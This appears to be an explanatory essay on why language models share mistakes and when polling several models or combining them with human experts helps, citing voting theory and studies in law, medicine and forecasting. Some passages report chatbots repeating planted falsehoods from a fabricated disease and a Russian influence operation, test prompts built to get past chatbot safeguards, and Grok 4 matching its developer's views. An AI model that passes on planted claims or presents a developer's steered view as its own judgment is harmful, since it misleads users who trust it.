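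Questions without answer options rule out two causes of shared mistakes, which are tempting wrong options and a preference for certain letters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough numerical estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Two models' average errors on each problem correlated at 0.83, or at about 0.65 by methods that give less weight to extreme errors. Models from the same family did not have noticeably more correlated errors than other pairs. Removing the 5.5% of problems with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the answer key were not its main cause. The two remaining explanations are that the models learned from similar text and that something about the problems misleads everyone.

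### Why separately trained models fail alike

The most obvious cause of these shared mistakes is that every large developer trains its models on much of the same public text. That would explain why choosing a model from a different company helps so little.

Developers also train models to imitate other models' answers, a method known as distillation. DeepSeek, for example, trained a version of Meta's Llama on the output of its own R1 model. The new model picks up the original's mistakes along with its skills, so a user who consulted both would get some of the same mistakes from each. Companies don't always disclose what they have trained on, and undisclosed distillation could explain the shared mistakes of a pair like text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, though nobody has shown that it took place.

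Tuning methods could have a similar effect. Spiro suggests that when companies tune models on human ratings, the models may converge on the same idea of a helpful answer, including how confident it should sound. If raters at several companies prefer a definite diagnosis to "it could be either", their chatbots will all tend to be too definite about the same ambiguous rashes. Spiro also mentions that the models share the same basic architecture, the transformer.

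These explanations are plausible, but the studies above compare finished models, so they cannot separate the causes. To do that, researchers could train several small models with the same method, some on the same text and others on text that doesn't overlap, and measure how much the shared text adds to κ.

### One planted source, several chatbots

When chatbots repeat something that one person made up, there is much less doubt about the cause. Nobody would arrive at the name "bixonimania" independently, because Osmanovic Thunström's team invented the disease. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, lists ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that passed it on as real. (Copilot runs largely on OpenAI's models, so it was never fully separate from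 ChatGPT anyway.)

Asking human experts does not fully protect against these mistakes. According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the fake studies as legitimate sources in a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper.

In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He had not, but six of the ten answered that he had, The Decoder reports. The claim came from a Russian influence operation. According to TechBriefly, the operation used a fake article in the style of a Romanian news outlet, with AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Several of the six chatbots cited pages from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites.

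The chance that two of the ten chatbots, picked at random, had both repeated the story was one in three. A user who followed the links might have noticed that both answers relied on the same network, but mistakes that chatbots learn in training don't come with links to their source.

Web search has probably made this kind of overlap more common. In NewsGuard's tests, the share of responses that contained false claims about the news rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Mezha reports that NewsGuard's Mackenzie Sadeghi attributes the rise to chatbots that used to decline such questions and now answer them from search results, which propagandists can fill with planted pages. A later test of eleven chatbots, in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), found false claims in more than 28% of responses. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because some of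 the prompts assumed the false claim was true and others tried to get round the chatbots' safeguards, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

In the 2025 test, Inflection's Pi repeated false claims 57% of the time and Claude 10%, the lowest rate of the ten chatbots. Claude was still one of the six that repeated the story about Grosu, so a user who chose it for its good record could have received the same planted story as a user of Pi.

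## What the agreement of several models adds

If two chatbots disagree about a patient's rash, she might ask a third and go with the majority. Companies do something similar when they put a question to several models, or to one model many times, and keep the most common answer. The mathematical case for voting, which is more than two centuries old, assumes that the voters' errors are unrelated.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

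In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about juries that decide a yes-or-no question by majority. Suppose an odd number n of jurors are each right with probability p, and their opinions are conditionally independent. The probability that exactly k of them are right is

n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the probability that the majority is right. If p is more than one half, the total approaches 1 as the jury grows. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78%, and fifteen such jurors reach 95%. If p is less than one half, the total approaches 0 instead, so a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

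*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to committees of language models. The theorem assumes conditional independence, which fails for these committees. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, notes that later versions of the theorem predict worse results when voters' errors are positively correlated. How much worse the results are depends on how many questions mislead most of the voters. The table illustrates this with an invented example in which every model is right 70% of the time overall.

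| Panel | 1 model | 3 models | 15 models | 101 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are unrelated | 70% | 78% | 95% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| One question in five misleads most models | 70% | 76% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| Two questions in five mislead most models | 70% | 72% | 69% | 61% | 60% |

In the second row, each model is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones. In the third row, the figures are 90% and 40%. A very large panel gets every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong, so adding models to the panel in the third row eventually makes it less accurate. The error correlations in these two rows are 0.19 and 0.29, both below the average of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine real models.

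### Polling when nothing can check the answer

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling makes models more truthful on questions that no program can check. (The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.) The abstract mentions five benchmarks, but the paper describes four sets of yes-or-no questions. The sets on general facts, common sense and events after the models' training have 100 questions each. The fourth has 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

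Five open models each answered every question 25 times, and the researchers also pooled all 125 answers to each question. No method they tried for combining answers did consistently better than a single answer. On the factual questions, taking the majority of a model's 25 answers raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% and another's from 75% to 77%, but barely changed the other three. On the expert questions, two models improved slightly and three got slightly worse. Giving more weight to some answers, such as confident ones, helped on some question sets and hurt on others.

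Correlated errors, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation. Condorcet's theorem guarantees an improvement only if voters are right more than half the time. No method beat chance on the forecasts, and even independent voters gain nothing by voting if they are only guessing. On the expert questions, the models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, so a majority of independent voters with the same record would nearly always be wrong. These scores are so far below 50% partly because the makers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models could answer. The other two sets are a fairer test of voting, but they have 100 questions each, too few to reliably detect an improvement of a few points.

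Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the models are alike. The researchers showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models chose the same letter more often than chance would predict, with correlations as high as 0.35. So models can agree without sharing any knowledge or misconception about the subject of a question.

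### Why voting works better in mathematics and code

When its answers can be checked, a panel of models needs only one to be correct. If one program in 25 works, running the tests will identify it, whereas a vote would almost certainly choose a program that fails.

Voting can also help in mathematics without a checker, because wrong answers can vary more than on a yes-or-no question. If a model gets a problem right in 30 attempts out of 100, and no single wrong number appears more than 10 times, the most common answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, the 70 wrong attempts would all give the same answer and outvote the 30 right ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that voting over eight answers, without a checker, removed about a quarter of the models' errors on 500 mathematics problems.

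Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute the success of polling in mathematics to checkers alone. But their results also show that wrong answers don't always scatter. On problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong responses in MATH, a standard problem set, depending on the model. On AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, the range was 20% to 63%.

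Diagnosis falls between these cases. The patient's rash could be any of dozens of conditions, so careless mistakes may be spread across many of them, but most of the wrong answers will be one of a few similar-looking conditions, such as eczema.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This average is somewhat too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, where the match is automatic. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

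At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this shows almost nothing about what the models know. With four options per question, if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. Manrique and colleagues nevertheless take the 98.4% to mean that the models collectively know the answers and that voting fails to recover them.

Gemini's win over the vote is also weaker evidence against voting than it seems. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. On average, trusting the vote would have worked better than picking a model at random. The vote lost to Gemini, the best model, partly because it gave equal weight to Command R, which was right only 58% of the time. *RAL2M* (2026) describes the general danger that several weak models making the same mistakes can outvote a strong one.

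Some of the shared failures came from the questions themselves, not from the law. A few of the hardest questions referred to a document that the researchers had not supplied, and one contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models also tended to miss questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above". More votes would not have prevented these failures, but better questions might have.

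### Asking one model many times

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is the extreme case of consulting a panel whose members share their errors, because repetition can correct only random mistakes.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, thirty rough numerical estimates from one model were typically worth about 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Letting copies of a model see and discuss one another's answers reduced the spread of their estimates by 93% but hardly improved their accuracy, and models that simply revised their own answers did about as well. Unanimity after a discussion between chatbots is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

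Voting has even fewer errors to correct when the models are better. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 got two of 77 questions wrong on a law-school admission test, and a vote over five answers did no better. On a set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of its answers and changed no correct answers to wrong ones.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined whether repeating a question can help a user tell which answers to trust. It used 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from three models in the GPT-4.1 family. Each participant asked a model each question 50 times. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

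The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. But the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was weakest for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 on 77% of the science questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate, so the larger model's extra consistency did not indicate extra knowledge.

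Some of this consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although with so few questions the true change could be much smaller. Repeating a multiple-choice question is a slightly better test if the user changes the order of the options each time.

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, but the GPT-4.1 models do not. Althoubi tested the effect of such reasoning using two Qwen3 models in which a user can switch it on or off. Since nothing else about the model changes, any difference must come from the reasoning. For each problem, the study estimated the probability that two wrong answers would be the same. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 65% to 77% on the science questions and from 38% to 51% on the MATH problems.

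When Althoubi kept only the problems that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes, the probability still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. This suggests that reasoning doesn't have this effect only because it solves the easier problems and leaves the hard ones.

Reasoning also made wrong answers much rarer. The share of problems where fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting removed about the same fraction of errors from reasoning models as from others on the MATH problems. A reasoning model's answer is therefore more likely to be right, but asking again is less likely to expose a wrong one.

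### When mixed panels help

Combining estimates from different models can reduce errors that remain when one model is asked repeatedly, provided the models err in different directions. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) showed photographs to GPT-4o mini, a Qwen model and a Llama model and asked for numerical estimates, such as a person's weight or a product's price. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the middle estimate was closer than any single model usually came. Overall, the middle estimate from the three models was generally better than any one model's, and it was more accurate than 68% of individual guesses on average. Asking the same model again with more randomness did not help significantly.

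These were small models from 2024, but mixed panels have also succeeded at classification. *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a panel on 200 samples, and a plain majority vote identified types of malicious software more accurately than any single model in the panel.

Such successes are possible but not typical. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested all 4,060 possible three-model panels from a pool of 30 models on difficult multiple-choice questions. The majority vote beat the panel's best member in only 10% of panels. That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because it uses the same questions to choose the best member and to test it. When Kim chose the best member on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of panels. Both figures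 understate the benefit of voting for a user who doesn't know which chatbot is best for rashes, since she might otherwise pick the worst.

The panels that gained most had members of similar accuracy that made different mistakes. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found that giving two models equal influence improved results when they were about equally good and complemented each other. When one was much better, the weaker one helped only if it had between a twelfth and a sixth of the influence. Kim likewise found that, among panels of similar ability, those whose members more often failed together gained less from voting.

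Similar accuracy mattered in the test on rough estimates. Mixing five models of about the same accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with asking each model repeatedly. Yet *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat repeated answers from the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five, the members' average accuracy predicted the result almost perfectly, while the correlation between their errors had almost no predictive value.

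A program can sometimes do better than a plain vote by learning from past questions which answers to trust. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained such a program on the answers of three small models, and it beat the best of them by 4.6 percentage points. A plain vote scored 3.5 points lower than the best model, so the improvement came from how the program used the answers.

### What a split reveals

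How often models disagree depends on how hard the questions are and which models are compared. On 67% of the Colombian questions, some of the 15 models were right and others wrong, but several of the 15 are weak. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were wrong on 9.5% and 13.1% of the questions, so they must have given different answers on somewhere between about 4% and 23% of them. Leading models disagree more on harder material. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions and found that their usual answers differed on 37% to 52% of them, depending on the Claude model.

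If a question has one right answer, a split proves that at least one model is wrong, but unanimity doesn't prove that they are all right. Shared errors also reduce the reliability of a unanimous answer much more than that of a majority answer. For the panel of three models in the second row of the first table, where one question in five is misleading, a unanimous answer would be right 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority 70% if the models' errors were unrelated. With the shared errors, the figures are 85% and 68%. Someone who wrongly assumes that chatbots are independent will therefore trust a unanimous answer far too much, but a majority answer only slightly too much.

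The Colombian results can be used to estimate how much agreement or disagreement among the models should change a user's confidence in the best model's answer. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so when they were unanimous, they were right at least 95% of the time. On the 205 questions where some were right and some wrong, Gemini, the best model, was right 88% of the time and the majority vote 79%. A user who knew only Gemini's overall record should be 90.5% confident in its answer. If the other 14 models all agree with it, her confidence should rise to at least 95%, but if the models split, it should fall only to 88%. The drop is small because weak models caused many of the splits.

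Disagreement between two strong models would be a more serious warning. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 alone was wrong on about half the science questions. When it gave the same answer as one of the Claude models, both were wrong between a fifth and just under half of the time. Agreement between models from different companies was therefore evidence of accuracy, but far from enough to settle a question. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about five expected by chance.

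A second model's answer can still be a better guide than the first model's own confidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method in which a second model reads the first one's answer and software calculates how improbable the second model finds its wording. On a broad multiple-choice examination, this separated right answers from wrong ones better than the first model's own uncertainty did, in 12 of 15 pairs of models. (For a single model, the comparison is less clear. On 50 science questions, Ding found that GPT-4.1 mini's consistency tracked its accuracy slightly better than its stated confidence did, but the difference could easily be chance.)

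A second model is especially useful when the first always gives the same answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of cases in which models were most consistent with themselves and found that other models still disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. Someone who has received the same diagnosis from one chatbot five times would therefore learn more by asking a different chatbot than by asking the first one again.

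If the second chatbot disagrees, the patient has a good reason to see a dermatologist or ask for a biopsy, but she still doesn't know which diagnosis is right. A second chatbot also can't reveal an error that both share. On six of Ding's 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were wrong.

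## Whether AI and human experts make the same mistakes

A dermatologist can correct two chatbots that share a wrong diagnosis only if she doesn't make the same mistake. A patient who saw the dermatologist first needs to know how often a chatbot would give a different answer when she is wrong. If models only repeat the consensus, they should fail wherever experts fail. If they add something despite their dependence, they should share some but not all of the experts' mistakes. A model with a source of its own should share few of them, at least on questions like the ones that trained it. Most direct comparisons fit the middle view, because people and models make many of the same mistakes, though usually fewer than two models do.

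### When a second judge improves on the first

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much a person and a machine gain by pooling their judgements. In their model, each judge gives every possible answer a score. The right answer tends to score higher than the wrong ones, but random errors in the scores can hide this. A judge's strength is the average gap between right and wrong answers, divided by the typical size of the errors. If a human has strength h, a machine has strength m, and their errors correlate at ρ, the best way of combining their scores has strength

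**s = √((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²))**

Suppose a doctor and a chatbot are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Together they would be right 88% of the time if their errors were unrelated, 84% if the errors had a correlation of 0.4, and 81% if the correlation were 0.9.

A large gap in accuracy also removes the gain. If the chatbot is right 97% of the time and the correlation is 0.4, adding the doctor's opinion leaves the figure at 97%. The weaker judge adds nothing at all when ρ equals the weaker strength divided by the stronger, which is about 0.45 in this case. (Above that point the formula gives a gain again, because the weaker judge's score reveals errors that both share, and a computer could subtract them. A patient with two spoken opinions can't.)

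Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 4,800 distorted photographs, which 145 people and five image-recognition programs sorted into 16 categories. The errors of a person and a program correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs. A program somewhat less accurate than a person could therefore help that person more than a second person would. But a mixed pair beat both two people and two programs only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. The low correlation may not apply to chatbots, because they learn to predict what people write, whereas these programs learned to recognise images.

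The gain also depended on knowing how confident each side was. On the most distorted photographs, the mixed pairs were right 75% of the time when the method used both sides' confidence and corrected for their typical errors, and 64% when it did neither. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives the same two requirements for language models, that the errors must differ and that each side must be right more often when it is more confident.

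All this assumes that someone knows how accurate the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked what a person can do if she doesn't. In their model she knows only the least amount δ by which the AI's answers vary together with the truth, and the greatest amount γ by which its errors vary together with her own. She can be sure of gaining from the AI only if

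**γ < δ × (the share of the variation in her own judgements that is error)**

The more accurate an expert is, the less an AI's mistakes can overlap with hers if its verdict is to help her. A leading dermatologist would need an AI whose mistakes were almost unrelated to hers, while a medical student could benefit from one that shared many of his.

According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), seeing an AI's answer would never make someone less accurate if she weighed it perfectly, but it would help her less the more its information overlapped with hers. People who overlook the overlap can end up less accurate than they were alone.

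### Doctors and models on the same cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful medical comparison. It covers 2,133 written cases from Human Dx, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians submitted more than 40,000 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five possible diagnoses for each case.

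Individual physicians named the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, but in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model had missed, depending on the model. The rate on missed cases would have been about 51% if physicians' errors were unrelated to the models' errors, and zero if physicians had failed wherever the models did. The actual rates imply an error correlation of about 0.3.

When a physician and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did. As a result, adding one physician's answer improved the accuracy of the five models' combined answer, even though the five models together did better than 85% of physicians.

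These gains are probably larger than they would be in a clinic. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones, and Zöller and colleagues treat the improvement as an upper bound. More importantly, doctors also wrote and reviewed the correct answers, so the study cannot show a model correcting a mistake that the whole profession makes.

An older test avoids this problem because the correct answers came from laboratories. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) gave 171 human experts and several models two versions of the summary of a recent neuroscience article, one with the real result and one with a plausible false result. The experts picked the real version 63.4% of the time, and the models picked it 81.4% of the time.

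Luo and colleagues also compared how difficult each of the 200 summaries was for the models and for human experts. Difficulty for a model correlated with difficulty for human experts at only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. This is evidence against the repetition view, because the models had learned neuroscience largely from what neuroscientists wrote, yet had trouble with different summaries. But the 0.15 is probably too low, because the difficulty for humans was estimated by averaging yes-or-no guesses from a limited number of experts. Those averages are noisy, and noise weakens correlations.

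*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) had much better human data, with 10,000 players for each newspaper word puzzle. It found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between how hard people found an answer and how often models missed it, with the highest values for commercial models. Word puzzles are very different from expert judgement, but the result suggests that some of the gap in the neuroscience test came from noise.

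### Newer models

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with newer models on 3,957 questions, on subjects from cultural customs to whether an AI system had lied. Three paid online workers answered each question, and their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60.

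We can estimate from these figures how much the model's verdict should change the confidence of someone who already knows the human answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the questions had been yes-or-no. Her confidence in the human answer should rise from 62.5% to 69% when the model agreed with it, and fall to 45% when the model disagreed. The model's agreement is therefore some evidence, but much weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. If the model's errors had been unrelated to the people's, agreement would have raised her confidence to 76%.

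The workers weren't experts, and the researchers chose question sets on which models scored below 70%, so people had more room than usual to help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier, similar study, found that people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of 952 questions. Questions about deception made up a third of that 8.9% but less than a fifth of the whole set.

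People and models can make similar reasoning mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested both on everyday problems and found that changing a single word, or the way a problem was framed, could cause both to fail on the same items. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted errors into types and found that each type made up roughly the same share of models' errors as of people's, although the order of the problems affected models less consistently than it affected people. People and models can make the same types of error on different questions, so the second finding is weaker evidence of dependence than the first.

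The table lists the correlations. The studies measured them differently, so comparisons within a row are more meaningful than comparisons between rows.

| Study | Task | A model and people | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Sorting distorted photographs | 0.4 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Luo and colleagues | Predicting neuroscience results | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Zöller and colleagues | Diagnosing written cases | about 0.3 | higher, but not expressed as a correlation |
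| Shi and colleagues | Safety, reasoning and factual questions | 0.41 | 0.60 |

### Forecasts, crowds and market prices

Forecasts are scored against actual events, so expert opinion cannot distort the scoring here either. AI systems have caught up quickly. In February 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems were level with the best human forecasters on its own set of questions. By September an AI had won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that tournament results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. Astral Codex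 Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI systems still seem weaker than the best people at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

Equal accuracy doesn't show whether an AI adds anything to what people already think. To find that out, researchers blend the two forecasts. Let M be the mean squared error of a market's prices, A that of the AI, ρ the correlation between their errors, and w the AI's weight in the blend. The blend's error is

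w²A + (1 − w)²M + 2w(1 − w)ρ√(AM)

Giving the AI a little weight reduces the error only if ρ is below √(M/A). As in the formula for judges, a less accurate source helps only if its errors differ enough from those of the more accurate one.

*ForecastGym* (2026) reports a case that narrowly fails this test. The average forecast of four models had an error of 0.219 and the market price had an error of 0.176, so blending them could beat the price only if their errors had a correlation below 0.90. An equal blend had an error of 0.189, and a blend with a weight of only 0.2 on the models had an error of 0.179. Both results imply a correlation of about 0.92, so giving the models any positive weight would have made the forecast worse than the price alone.

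*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found the opposite on heavily traded markets. The market price was more accurate than its AI system, but a blend that gave the AI about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. On a second, easier set of market questions, the AI beat the price, and blending in the price didn't improve the AI's forecasts. These results don't contradict those in *ForecastGym*, because the two papers tested different AI systems on different markets.

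Timing can distort such comparisons because a market price reflects news that appeared after a model's training ended. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) corrected for this by using the market price on each model's training cutoff date. Every model was still less accurate than the market, with an average error 1.95 times as large. A model with that average error would help only if the correlation between its errors and the market's were below about 0.72.

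Byun and Wilder report a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and GPT-5 models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's question set. This would strongly support the repetition view, but the figure is hard to trust because the people's mean squared error was 0.514, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Errors that large may mean that forecasts were matched to outcomes incorrectly, which would push both sides' errors in the same direction. Even with good data, errors measured against the same yes-or-no outcomes correlate strongly, as Spiro's results for pairs of models illustrated. When people and models predicted the size of effects in 43 social-science experiments, their errors correlated at only 0.22.

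Byun and Wilder then tried to make the models more useful by telling them to reason against the usual view. For the experiments, this changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. But the models' errors also grew, and combining their predictions with the human ones reduced the error by only about 6%. Such an instruction can make a model disagree with people more without giving it new evidence.

### When the model has seen the price

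Suppose a market puts an event at 70%, and an AI that has not seen the price would say 50%, because its own evidence favours neither side. The AI then sees the price and answers 66%. A user who started with even odds and treats the 70% and the 66% as independent opinions multiplies odds of 2.33 by odds of 1.94 and ends up 82% confident. She should have stayed at 70%, because everything in the AI's answer that favoured the event came from the price.

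Researchers often show models the market price. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls it the most powerful single input on market questions, and a program that only repeats the price scores well. A high score from a model that has seen the price is therefore poor evidence that its forecast adds any information beyond the price. An AI that searches the web may also find the price even when researchers don't provide it.

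An AI that sees the market price can still improve on it. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether company executives would use particular words when presenting their results. The model received relevant documents and the market's probability, which it had to evaluate rather than simply adopt. Combining its answer with the price improved the forecasts. These markets are narrow, and reading a lot of text probably helps more in them than in most others. But the method is sound, because it measures how much the model adds to a price that both sides already know.

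### Who is right when the AI dissents

A model that disagrees with the consensus may have made a random error or found something the experts missed. Random errors carry no information, as in the noisy copier example, so disagreement matters only to the extent that the model is more likely to disagree when the experts are wrong than when they are right.

Suppose that a model disagrees with experts on 5% of the questions the experts get right and 50% of those they get wrong. Its disagreement multiplies the odds that the experts are right by 0.05/0.50, or 0.1. If experts are right on 80% of such questions, confidence in their answer should fall from 80% to 29%, so the model is probably right. If they are right on 98%, confidence should fall only to 83%. The model detects the same share of mistakes in both cases, but most of its disagreements in the second case will be false alarms because the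 experts are rarely wrong.

Zöller and colleagues' figures show the same contrast. The table, calculated from their rounded percentages, compares one physician and the combined answer of five physicians with the models that missed the fewest and the most diagnoses.

| Comparison | Only the human side named the diagnosis | Only the model named it |
|---|---|---|
| Best model and one physician | 10% of cases | 25% of cases |
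| Best model and five physicians | 19% | 7% |
| Weakest model and one physician | 21% | 15% |
| Weakest model and five physicians | 35% | 4% |

When only the best model or a single physician had the right answer, it was the model more than two times in three. When the model was compared with five physicians combined, the physicians were the ones who had it nearly three times in four. A good chatbot's disagreement with a patient's own doctor therefore deserves much more weight than its disagreement with a group of doctors. The models in this study date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones are more accurate, so the result against five physicians may now be different.

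In Shi and colleagues' study, the model was right on 55% of the questions that either the model or the humans, but not both, answered correctly. The researchers accepted question sets in which as few as 90% of the reference answers were correct, so some apparent human or model successes may be errors in the answer key. These errors matter more for disputed questions than for the rest, because the model and the humans are more likely to disagree when the official answer is wrong.

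When people and an AI disagree, it is also hard to tell in advance which side is right. Always picking the right side would have given correct answers to 78% of Shi and colleagues' questions. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and human answers, and even the best selection rule for each did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than always trusting the better side. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a trained selector kept the AI's answer on 76 of the 85 questions that only people had answered correctly. The AI's average confidence on those 76 was 70%, so its confidence level gave little warning that it was wrong.

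Betting is a harsher test, since a dissenter who is usually wrong loses money. Hindustan Times reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch bets on questions where its AI's forecasts differ from the market's, and that its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These cases show that dissent can be profitable, but not how often it is. A 6% gain over a few months could be luck, the Preseen developer's return was the sixth-best in the market's history, and AI bettors who lost money are less likely to be reported.

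A model that disagrees with experts can sometimes prove its claim, for example with a machine-checked proof. A patient's chatbot can at least propose a test, such as a biopsy, that would distinguish its diagnosis from the doctor's.

### Dissent that comes from the developer

A model can also depart from the consensus because its developer has steered it. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on contested subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said that when asked for its opinion, the model had looked for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could match the company's view. The company then changed the model's instructions. By xAI's account, nobody had told Grok to consult Musk's posts, but a user would still have received his view as if it were the AI's.

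This kind of dissent isn't random, so it will persist if the user repeats the question, but it is no better evidence than the developer's opinion. If Grok and Musk both disagree with most economists about a tax, that should count as one dissent. Asking a model from a company with no stake in the question is a better check than asking the same model again. Steering can also produce agreement. A company that fears complaints might train its chatbot to endorse official medical advice regardless of the evidence, and the chatbot's agreement would then add no evidence that the advice is right.

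### Experts who ask an AI first

An expert's opinion can also depend on the AI's. If a dermatologist asks a chatbot about a rash before she gives her opinion, and her patient later gets the same diagnosis from that chatbot, the patient may have heard the chatbot's opinion both times.

Shi and colleagues measured how seeing a model's suggestions before judging affects people's accuracy. In one version, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a reason for each. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on the questions it got right. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the two effects nearly cancelled. In the other version, Gemini divided each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. People's accuracy fell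 from 36.2% to 21.8% where Gemini was wrong.

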